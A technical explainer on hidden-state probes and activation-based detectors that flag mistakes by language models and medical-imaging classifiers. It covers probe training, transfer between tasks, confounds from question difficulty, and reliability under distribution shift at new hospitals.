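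On a yes/no task, a language model's answers fall into the same four outcome groups. If the question is whether a film review is positive, a "yes" is a true or false positive and a "no" is a true or false negative. Most studies instead use open questions, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", which have no positive class, so the answer can only be right or wrong.

### How to train a probe

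The procedure is much the same as for an image classifier. Researchers ask the language model questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and store the hidden states at a chosen token, such as the last token of the question. The main addition is choosing a layer, which researchers do by training a probe on each of several layers and picking the layer with the highest AUROC on questions set aside for this purpose. They then train a new probe on that layer and test it on further questions, including some from other datasets.

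Logistic regression is a common choice of probe. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used something even simpler. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model answered correctly, did the same for the rest, and took the difference w between the two averages. A new hidden state h then gets the score

score = (h − m) · w / |w|

where m is the midpoint between the two averages and |w| is the length of w. Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers, and that the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (0, −3) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and m is (1.5, −1). A question with the hidden state (2.5, 1) scores (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 2.2. The score is positive, so the model will probably answer correctly.

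This probe needs little training data. It performed well after training on 160 questions, and training on 2,560 gave the same results as training on 48,540. However, the researchers had chosen datasets on which the models were often wrong, so the probe had many mistakes to learn from.

### Choosing the layer and the token

Early work established that a model's hidden states and self-assessments contain some information about its mistakes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied two confidence estimates. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a trained estimate of whether the model can answer a question. P(IK) partly carried over to new tasks but was poorly calibrated there.

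Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, SAPLMA, to classify statements as true or false from a language model's hidden states. They used 6,084 statements about six topics, each time testing SAPLMA on a topic left out of its training. With the language model OPT-6.7b, its average accuracy was 71% using layer 20 of 32 and 64% using the last layer. OPT-6.7b itself was about 54% accurate when shown a few examples and asked whether the statements were true. But most of the statements came from tables of facts, so these results are only weak evidence of how well SAPLMA would detect mistakes in a model's own answers.

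Orgad, Toker and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that the choice of token matters too. They looked at the exact answer tokens, the ones that determine whether an answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Winobias is a set of sentences in which gender stereotypes can mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to.

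| Error score | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, Winobias | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Lowest logit among the exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
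| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Probes on middle to later layers usually worked best. At the exact answer token, the probe beat every other method, but its lead over the lowest logit was only 0.04 on trivia and 0.06 on maths with Llama. The lead was much larger on Winobias, perhaps because the probe learned from graded answers to similar sentences, while the logits and P(True) use no such grades. The probe could have learned to recognise sentences that go against a stereotype, where a model is more likely to make mistakes.

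### Predictions before the answer

Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They trained the probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and then tested them on other datasets. The best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the model.

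They compared the probes with two alternatives. One was a classifier trained on a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text, so it had no access to the hidden states of the model it was judging. The other was the model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. These AUROCs are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
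|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (familiar) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, a classifier using the question's text outperformed the probe for five of the six models. The hidden states helped only on new datasets, where the text classifier's patterns no longer held. The models' stated confidence performed poorly on average, but its performance varied a lot. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, it scored 0.913 on simple arithmetic, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

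None of the methods worked on the word problems, and training the probe on more trivia questions didn't help. A probe trained on word problems did much better on them, so the hidden states contain relevant information, but it doesn't lie along the direction that a probe learns from trivia. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, with exceptions such as cities and notable people.

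Some of the measured success doesn't help users. The researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and these replies had especially low scores, but users can recognize them without a probe. Orgad and colleagues excluded refusals for this reason.

The check gives similar results on code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether a model's first attempt would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, which may be because longer prompts describe harder tasks. As a control, the researchers removed the part of each activation that varies linearly with prompt length. This accounts for one sign of difficulty, but a hidden state can reflect many others.

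### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long workings and often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether these answers were correct. They split the workings at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, to find and grade the answer in each part. The probes took as input the last layer's hidden state at the part's final token. They could have one hidden layer, but many of the best were linear, with no hidden layer.

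The table shows how well probes for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, carried over between tasks. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH and AIME contain competition problems, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Training data | AUROC on GSM8K | AUROC on MATH | AUROC on AIME | AUROC on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
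| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on GSM8K worked well on MATH, and vice versa, but probes trained on maths did poorly on logic puzzles. Probes trained on logic puzzles did better on maths. On AIME, the logic-puzzle probe matched the 0.80 score of a probe trained on AIME itself.

The probabilities carried over less well than the rankings. Zhang and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On AIME, this error was 0.10 for the probe trained on AIME and between 0.25 and 0.31 for the other three. A threshold chosen on school maths could flag far too many or too few competition answers.

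The probe could also predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had finished working it out. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a part of the reasoning, 69% halfway through, and 79% at its peak. Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop the model once an intermediate answer looked reliable, which cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

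*What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that probes for larger models give better probabilities in maths, with a Brier score of 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B (lower is better). This may be because larger models are usually right more often, rather than because their probes are better. Giving every answer a probability of 0.80 yields a Brier score of 0.16 for a model that is right 80% of the time, and giving every answer 0.86 yields 0.12 for a model that is right 86% of the time.

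A grade for the final answer doesn't show where a long chain of reasoning went wrong, so *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also trains probes on a label for individual steps. The model continues several times from a given step, and the label is the share of those continuations that reach a correct answer.

### Transfer to unrelated tasks

Orgad and colleagues ran the widest test of transfer, training and testing probes on every pairing of ten datasets. For each pair, they report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. This number can never be below 0.5, so the fact that most of their values are above 0.5 doesn't by itself show that the probes transfer. A probe that ranks the answers backwards also scores as well as one that ranks them correctly, and a user without graded answers from the new task couldn't tell the two apart.

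Even by this generous measure, the probes rarely did better than the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. Most exceptions were pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. So for an unfamiliar task, the model's own token scores are usually as good a guide as a probe, and using them requires no training.

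*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its probes, trained on simple factual statements, also worked on multiple-choice questions and summaries. In those tests the prompt contained the relevant facts, so a probe could succeed if the hidden states showed whether an answer agreed with the prompt. When a probe filtered answers sampled from a language model, it accepted 80% of them, but only 64% of the accepted answers were correct.

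### Does the model "know" that it is wrong?

A hidden state reflects the topic and difficulty of the question, so a probe can learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. This is a simpler explanation for many of the results that several of these papers present as evidence that language models know when they are wrong.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of science questions and 30% of history questions correctly, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A probe that recognises only the topic gives every history question the same high error score and every science question the same low one. Its AUROC is 0.81 (counting ties as half), although it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones within either topic.

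Seo and colleagues found this pattern in ParaRel, a set of factual questions. Llama 3 8B's success rate was close to 0 or 1 in many of the subject areas. The form of the question also matters, since a model can guess correctly on yes/no questions half the time. They estimate how well a predictor could do using only information about the question, and subtract this from its actual performance. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on information about the question. The subtraction is approximate because it assumes that the contributions of the question and the model are additive.

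A more direct control replaces the model's hidden states with those of a different model that has read the same question. If a probe detects only the question's difficulty, the replacement should work just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tried this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three factual datasets and two maths datasets. On the full test sets, the other model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own.

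This doesn't settle the matter, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of the questions, so hidden states that predict one model's success also predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states had a small advantage over the other model's. In a version of the experiment that included a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, the advantage on TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. They found no consistent advantage in maths. Even the small factual advantage overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because on these questions any sign that the other model will succeed is misleading.

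*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also gives evidence against the idea that a language model has special knowledge of whether its own answers are correct. A predictor trained on the answer records of several models worked on other model families without retraining, and it beat predictors trained specifically on those models.

These controls mostly concern predictions made from the question. Once the model has written an answer, researchers can remove the effect of difficulty by comparing different answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one their probe scored highest. This improved accuracy on trivia, Winobias and maths, so the hidden states at the answer tokens must contain information about the answer as well as the question.

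The same experiment compares the probe with choosing the most frequent answer among repeated samples. The probe's advantage reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including those where the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of the samples. The most frequent answer is always wrong on those questions, so the size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers grouped the questions. They did not test whether the level of agreement between samples predicts errors.

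Researchers can also build this control into the training data. *LUMOS* (2026) uses exactly one right and one wrong answer per question, so recognising hard questions does not help the probe tell right answers from wrong ones.

The visible text may contain much of the same information as the hidden states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct after 48 tokens of reasoning. Among cases where the model had not yet stated an answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Some of the signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question. But across different questions, a second language model fine-tuned to judge the visible text did about as well as the probe. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the figures are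 imprecise.

### A probe that follows the model's own verdict

A probe may also detect whether the model would endorse its answer, which usually but not always matches whether the answer is right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by asking each model, after it had answered, whether its answer was correct. The yes/no replies sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the model judged it right.

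| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "yes, it is correct" | True positive | False positive |
| Model says "no" | False negative | True negative |

Lu took the hidden states from the answer itself, before asking for a verdict, and tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The important cases are wrong answers judged right (false positives) and right answers judged wrong (false negatives). A probe that detects correctness should score the false negatives higher. Lu trained simple correctness probes on maths and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score the false positives higher. The chance that a random false positive outscored a random false negative was between 57% and 87%.

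Lu then used the averages of the four groups to calculate one direction for the model's verdict and another for correctness. The verdict direction carried over to the other subject every time, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that much of what carries over between tasks is the model's verdict on its answer, even when that verdict is wrong.

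The result is less damaging to the check than it appears, because checking a "yes" requires a probe to separate false positives from true positives, and Lu's main comparison is between false positives and false negatives. Suppose a probe adds 1 to its score for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, then adds 2 for a "yes" and subtracts 2 for a "no". True positives score 3, false positives 1, true negatives −1 and false negatives −3. False positives outscore false negatives, as Lu found, but right answers outscore wrong ones within each verdict. Such a probe would be useful with separate thresholds for "yes" and "no", while a single threshold of 0 would approve every false positive.

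Lu's figures don't show how often the verdict is wrong in practice, because the study kept only questions that the model answered correctly some of the time, and only answers on which its verdict was confident.

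## Does the check stay reliable in use?

Little direct evidence shows that the check stays reliable in use. Most tests of activation-based detectors use images from the same collection as the training data. In practice, the images will differ from the training data because they come from, for example, a new scanner, another country's roads, or the same production line a year later. This difference, called distribution shift, usually makes the primary network less accurate and can make the secondary classifier unreliable at the same time.

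### Benchmarks, new sites and live use

A benchmark test uses held-out cases from a standard collection. A retrospective test uses stored data from a new site or a later period. In live use, the check runs on new cases as they arrive, and someone records what each case turned out to be. Only live use shows whether people act on the check's flags and whether they make better decisions as a result.

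Nearly all the AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.95 reported for these detectors come from benchmarks, which can be very small in medicine. Dell'Aversana (2024), in *An introduction to Self-Aware Deep Learning for medical imaging and diagnosis*, describes a network that monitors its own activations and training progress. It classified breast tumours with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the best of the other methods. The data set has only 569 cases, so the difference amounts to about 24 tumours. The network also adjusts its design according to its validation results, which may inflate its accuracy in the comparison. The self-monitoring changes the network's settings during training and does not check individual predictions.

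Retrospective tests at new sites are rarer, and their results are mixed. Ma and colleagues found a gap in activations between good and bad tumour outlines, but it shrank by about a third on scans from another collection. In driving, Rahman and colleagues' alarm for missed road signs worked about as well on German images as on Belgian ones, but this was a fairly easy test because the two countries' signs look much alike.

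None of these studies recorded the outcomes of using a check in a working clinic or vehicle, and none covered industrial inspection. Claims about live performance in these fields are therefore extrapolated from stored data.

### How a shift affects both models

The secondary classifier learns to judge predictions by their activation values, which a new scanner can change. Suppose it has learned that a positive prediction from the three-unit mammogram network is suspect if the third activation is below 1.3. This rule separates the true positive and the false positive in the earlier example, whose third activations were 2.0 and 0.6. Now suppose that one new scanner produces paler images, which multiply every activation by 0.6, and another produces images with stronger contrast, which multiply them by 2.2.

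| Patch | Scanner | Activations | p(calcification) | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | Original | 1.2, 0, 2.0 | 0.73 | Approved |
| Calcification | Paler | 0.72, 0, 1.2 | 0.61 | Flagged, wrongly |
| No calcification | Original | 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.71 | Flagged |
| No calcification | Stronger contrast | 1.98, 0.22, 1.32 | 0.92 | Approved, wrongly |

The last row shows the most dangerous case. The stronger contrast makes the network more confident in its mistake and also stops the check from flagging it. The two models fail together because they use the same activations.

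A shift can also change which mistakes the network makes. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested both on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network, DenseNet-121, still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs (edema) well above patients without it, with an AUROC above 0.82. But its scores had shifted relative to the decision threshold, so it detected only 1 of 121 edema cases there, compared with 42% at the NIH.

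This is a large change for a detector of false negatives. Among X-rays where the network reported no edema, the share that had edema rose from a little over 1% to about 17%, so the odds of a miss rose roughly fifteenfold. If the activations of missed cases looked the same at both hospitals, an error score of 2% based on the old hospital's data would correspond to a real risk of about 23% at the new one. Other findings changed in the opposite direction. The second network, a vision transformer, detected 50% of collapsed lung areas (atelectasis) at the NIH and 70% at Stanford.

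Some new mistakes are also unlike anything in the secondary classifier's training data. Gorbett and Blanchard's detector, for instance, was much worse at catching adversarial examples when its training data contained none. The problem is harder when wrong predictions at a new site have the same pattern of activations as right ones.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that a second classifier might miss. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 on Stanford X-rays and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. They then examined heatmaps of its most confident predictions of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on the MIMIC-CXR images. The network relied mainly on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 true positives and in all 8 false positives. The researchers suggest that it had learned where the condition usually appears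 in its training images, rather than what it looks like. A second classifier would struggle to tell the true positives from the false positives if their activations were as similar as their heatmaps. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers compared a few heatmaps by eye, and a heatmap shows which part of an image the network relied on but not what it detected there.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much overall performance fell at the new site. The AUROC for detecting pneumothorax fell from 0.935 to 0.810 for DenseNet-121 and from 0.914 to 0.836 for ResNet-50, so DenseNet-121 did better than ResNet-50 at the original hospital but worse at the new site. For fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), both networks lost between 7 and 8 points. Differences in labelling may explain part of the drop, since radiologists labelled the 202 Stanford test images, while software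 labelled the MIMIC-CXR images.

Calibration from the original hospital did not help at the new one. Zhang and colleagues chose temperature-scaling constants on the Stanford validation images, but on MIMIC-CXR the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies barely changed. The average confidence of wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of network and condition, in one case from 0.721 to 0.764. This rise was inevitable because all four constants were below 1, and dividing the logits by such a number makes every prediction more confident. With a constant of 0.8, for example, the mammogram network's 0.73 would become 0.78.

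### An error detector at three hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues also tested how an error detector performs when it moves to a new hospital along with the network. Their detector was a logistic regression with two inputs, the margin (the distance between the network's logit and its decision threshold) and how stable the prediction was when they slightly altered the image. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients and used it unchanged at the other hospitals.

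They then added a third input, called enrichment, calculated from a heatmap of the network's evidence. Enrichment is the share of the heat inside the chest region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. If the region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, enrichment is 1.6. A low value might mean that the network used something irrelevant, such as a marker in the corner of the film.

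The heatmap is computed from the same feature maps as the activations that the check uses. DenseNet-121 averages each feature map in its last convolutional layer to produce one penultimate activation, then multiplies it by an output weight. The heatmap applies the same weights before averaging, so it shows how much each part of the image contributes to the class score. Enrichment therefore uses location information that averaging removes from the penultimate activations.

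The table shows results for DenseNet-121's positive predictions, so an AUROC here measures how well a score separates false positives from true positives.

| Hospital | Positive predictions that were wrong | AUROC, margin alone | AUROC, enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 64% | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
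| Hanoi | 57% | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

Adding enrichment did the most harm in Hanoi, even though enrichment was fairly informative there and useless at the first two hospitals. At the NIH, with the other two inputs held fixed, predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to use concentration as weak evidence of an error. In Hanoi, concentration was evidence that the prediction was right, so the detector's weight on it had the wrong sign.

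This is a concern for a check with 2,048 activations as inputs, because any of its weights could become misleading at a new site. But it is not a direct test of such a check, and the effect didn't appear in the vision transformer.

The margin held up better, and Chapagai and colleagues conclude that monitoring should rely mainly on the network's confidence. But the margin's AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.69 are far below the usual benchmark results. One reason is that the comparison covers only positive predictions, so the detector can't raise its AUROC by flagging positive predictions, which are wrong more often than negative ones. In addition, the NIH labels come from automatic analysis of written reports, so some apparent mistakes there may be labelling errors. Missed findings were easier to detect, with margin AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.84, because many of them had scores just below the threshold.

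Refitting the detector with labels from each hospital helped with missed findings but not with false positives. At Stanford, including enrichment in the refitted detector raised its AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the vision transformer. A deployer who wants to use more than the network's confidence will therefore probably need labelled cases from the new site.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

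Under distribution shift, flagging every unfamiliar input can reject correct predictions and miss wrong ones. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports that networks for outlining organs and tumours did well on some scans from new sources and failed on some scans of the familiar kind. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) aims for a detector that accepts correct predictions even when the image has changed in style or quality, and rejects wrong ones whatever their cause.

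"Peepholes", a method that Manovi, Capelli and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SVD-based Peephole and Clustering to Enhance Trustworthiness in DNN Classifiers*, show how far apart the two abilities can be. Manovi (2026), in *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*, extends the method to many layers. It works as follows:

1. At each chosen layer, reduce the activations to a few numbers, using the directions that the layer's own weights amplify most.
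2. Group past cases with similar numbers into clusters, and record how often each class occurs in each cluster.
3. For a new case, use its clusters to estimate how strongly each layer supports each class. The result is a map with one row per class and one column per layer.
4. Compare this map with the typical map for the predicted class. The similarity, between 0 and 1, is the confidence score.

Manovi tested the score on two networks trained on CIFAR-100. The last row covers five levels of blur, noise and other damage.

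| Task | VGG16, peepholes | VGG16, softmax | Vision transformer, peepholes | Vision transformer, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate wrong predictions from right ones | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Separate damaged images from clean ones | 0.70–0.78 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.65–0.76 |

Peepholes were better than the maximum softmax probability at detecting damaged images but worse at detecting the network's mistakes. In one of Manovi's examples, damage to an image lowered the peephole score from about 0.85 to 0.75, while the network still predicted the same class with a probability of 0.9999. Manovi presents this as a failure that the softmax probability doesn't show, but if the original prediction was right, the new one is too, and flagging it would be a false alarm.

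Such a score could still help monitor a whole system. If the average score falls after a hospital upgrades its scanner, the hospital has good reason to label some new cases, even if the score can't identify which predictions are wrong.

### The cost of withholding predictions

Each flag sends work to a person, and a shift in the input data can sharply increase that work. Ahmed, Dera and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging*, using a Bayesian neural network. Such a network learns a range of plausible values for each weight and outputs a variance with each prediction as a measure of uncertainty. The network withholds a prediction if its variance is above a threshold. Although this method differs from a check trained on activations, its withheld predictions also create work for a person.

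The researchers tested the check on three sets of small medical images: bowel tissue, skin lesions and organs in CT scans. They added random (Gaussian) noise at several levels. Averaged over their tests, accuracy on the retained images was 16 to 24 percentage points higher than on all images, but the network withheld slightly more than half of its predictions. Even on clean images, it withheld 20% to 61% of its predictions, depending on the data and the threshold.

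The next table shows the results for one fixed threshold on the CT images as the noise increases. The counts are per thousand images, calculated from the published percentages.

| Noise | Accuracy on all images | Images withheld | Mistakes among them | Mistakes left in the retained images | Accuracy on retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 220 | 83 | 15 | 98.1% |
| Low | 89.1% | 241 | 91 | 18 | 97.7% |
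| Medium | 78.1% | 346 | 161 | 59 | 91.0% |
| High | 42.5% | 586 | 412 | 164 | 60.5% |

With high noise, reviewers would have nearly three times as many images to read, and the retained predictions would still contain about eleven times as many mistakes. Yet flag precision rises from 38% to 70%, so a manager who looked only at that figure would think the system was improving.

The share of withheld predictions isn't a dependable alarm either. It rose along with the noise, and Ahmed and colleagues suggest treating a sudden rise as a sign of failure. But in their results for the bowel images, a moderate deliberate attack raised the share only from 36% to 45% at one threshold, while the network's overall accuracy fell from 84% to 21%. Only 26% of the predictions it kept under attack were right.

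A system can defer fewer cases to doctors by learning when to defer. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained 50 copies of a diagnostic network from different random starting points. A second network took the 50 outputs and two measures of their uncertainty, and either gave a diagnosis or deferred to a doctor. For pleural effusion, this system deferred 36% of patients to reach an F1 score of 0.96 on the rest, while a single network trained to diagnose or defer had to defer 69% to reach the same score. For heart attacks, the system raised the F1 score from 0.74 to 0.88 by deferring 38% of patients, compared with 55% for the single network.

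These rates may not hold in a hospital. Liu and colleagues removed cases from the larger group to get roughly equal numbers of patients with and without each condition, but most conditions are much rarer in practice. Their figures for how well the system and doctor perform together also assume that the doctor is always right.

Reviewers make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more when flag precision is low. In the earlier example of 10,000 patches, the check flagged 975 negative predictions, of which 120 were overlooked calcifications. Suppose the radiologist recognises 85% of those 120 and wrongly reports a calcification in 5% of the other 855. The radiologist then finds 102 calcifications, misses 18 and adds about 43 false alarms. This may still be a good trade, but it is worse than what a perfect reader would achieve.

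### What a reviewer learns from a flag

A reviewer can learn from an error score alone that a prediction may be wrong, but not why. A radiologist who sees a score of 0.40 next to a patch can only look at the patch again. Several methods give the reviewer more information than a score.

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) describes SelfChecker, which works out which class the features in each of several hidden layers most resemble. If most of these layers disagree with the network's final prediction, SelfChecker raises an alarm and suggests the class that matches the most layers. This suggestion can help when a network has to choose between ten digits, but with two classes it adds nothing to the alarm, because the alternative is always the other class.

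Another approach shows the reviewer similar past cases. In *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020) describe each unit's usual responses to training images of a class with two bell curves, one for each typical level of activity. A new image gets a code of ones and zeros showing whether each unit's activation falls within either of its usual ranges. The method retrieves the labelled images whose codes differ from the new image's code in the fewest places.

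To test whether the retrieved images were relevant, the researchers added artificial textures to brain scans and trained a network to sort the scans into two classes. Each class contained several hidden subtypes with different textures. A good retrieval would find scans of the same subtype, although the network had not been trained to tell subtypes apart. The retrieval score gives half its weight to the closest match, a quarter to the next, and so on. With four subtypes per class, the score averaged about 0.70 using the deepest convolutional layer and 0.45 using an early one.

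The test provides little evidence about flagged predictions because the network classified about 144 of the 145 test scans correctly, leaving almost no mistakes to explain. The method also draws its examples from a single class. For a false positive, the reviewer would presumably see the true positives that most resemble it, which could make the wrong answer look more convincing. Showing the closest examples from both classes would be fairer. Johnsen and colleagues retrieve similar past mistakes, which also avoids this problem.

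The peephole method's maps let a reviewer see how support for each class changes through the network. For a correctly classified sunflower, support for "sunflower" grew from layer to layer, with weaker support for "bee", probably because bees often appear in photographs of flowers. For an image that the network misclassified with high confidence, support shifted between several classes before settling on the wrong one. An engineer could use such a map to find two classes that the network confuses, but a radiologist would probably find it harder to use because it doesn't show what in the image caused the confusion.

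Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, compare a network's activations with words. They use CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and written descriptions in the same space. A linear map converts the penultimate activations of a ResNet-18 into that space, where the researchers measure how closely they match concepts such as "wheels", "metallic" and "ears". For every pair of 18 concepts, the method records which concept matches more closely. In a normal photograph of a truck, "wheels" should match better than "tail". The method arranges these 324 comparisons in a heatmap and flags a prediction if its heatmap looks more like those of past mistakes than those of past correct predictions.

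Such a flag could come with a readable reason, for example that the network predicted "truck" without much sign of wheels. But the detector performed poorly on the full test set, catching only 16.3% of the misclassifications and wrongly flagging 4.9% of the correct predictions. The test data contained about 41 mistakes, so the detector caught about 7 and raised about 59 false alarms.

The detection accuracy claimed in the same paper's introduction is about 80%. The results for individual classes are closer to that figure. The method caught between 50% and 100% of the mistakes in each class, but the classes averaged only about four mistakes each. For horses and similar animals, it also flagged 92% of the correct predictions. The overall figure of 16.3% can't be an average of class figures that are all at least 50%, so either the two sets of results come from different calculations or one of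 them is wrong.

None of these results shows that people make better decisions with an explanation. Stano and colleagues chose an automatic test to avoid an expensive study with medical experts, and Hu and colleagues, like Manovi, evaluated the detectors rather than their users. The best evidence about people is a randomised study of clinicians, cited by Chapagai and colleagues, in which explanations did not offset the harm caused by a systematically biased model.

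One possible reason is that, in their own heatmaps, DenseNet-121's heat was concentrated on the chest to almost the same degree for right and wrong positive predictions, so both would have looked plausible to a reviewer. A useful test would give one group of readers only a flag and another group the same flag with an explanation, then compare how many mistakes each group corrects and how many correct predictions it makes wrong.

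### What to measure, and when to start again

A deployer can first run the check with its flags recorded but not shown to anyone, to measure flag precision at the site's real error rate before the flags affect any decisions. The reviewers who label the cases should read flagged and unflagged ones mixed together, because knowing that a case was flagged could influence their judgement.

Flag precision doesn't measure the mistakes that the check misses. To estimate those, someone must label a random sample of the unflagged predictions. In the example of 10,000 patches, 7,725 negative predictions are unflagged, and 30 of them are overlooked calcifications. A random sample of 300 would contain only about one. Even if the sample contained none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean 77 overlooked calcifications instead of 30. Positive predictions take much less labeling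 to audit, because 90 of the 855 unflagged ones are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about ten errors.

Reviewer load also needs a limit, with a plan for when the flags exceed it. If radiologists can re-read 250 cases per thousand, the threshold in the CT example keeps flags within that limit for clean and slightly noisy images. With high noise, 586 per thousand are flagged. Raising the threshold would cut the flags to 250, but at least 325 of the 575 mistakes would then go unflagged, even if every flag were correct. In that case, it is safer to stop using the network until someone has found the cause.

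Different changes require different amounts of repeated work.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Mistakes become more or less common | Recalibrate the error scores and reset the flag threshold |
| New site, scanner or image processing | Label local cases, measure both models again, and refit the check if its performance has fallen |
| New decision threshold in the primary network | Reassign the outcome groups, retrain the secondary classifier and reset the flag threshold |
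| Primary network retrained or fine-tuned | Collect new activations and rebuild the check from the beginning |

The last rule applies even if the new network is just as accurate as the old one, because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose the first and third units of the mammogram network are swapped, along with all their weights. The network's predictions and probabilities stay the same, but the calcification patch now has the activations 2.0, 0 and 1.2 instead of 1.2, 0 and 2.0, so the rule that flags third activations below 1.3 raises a false alarm. Retraining from a new random starting point can reorder all the units, and testing the primary network's accuracy would not reveal that the check had stopped working.
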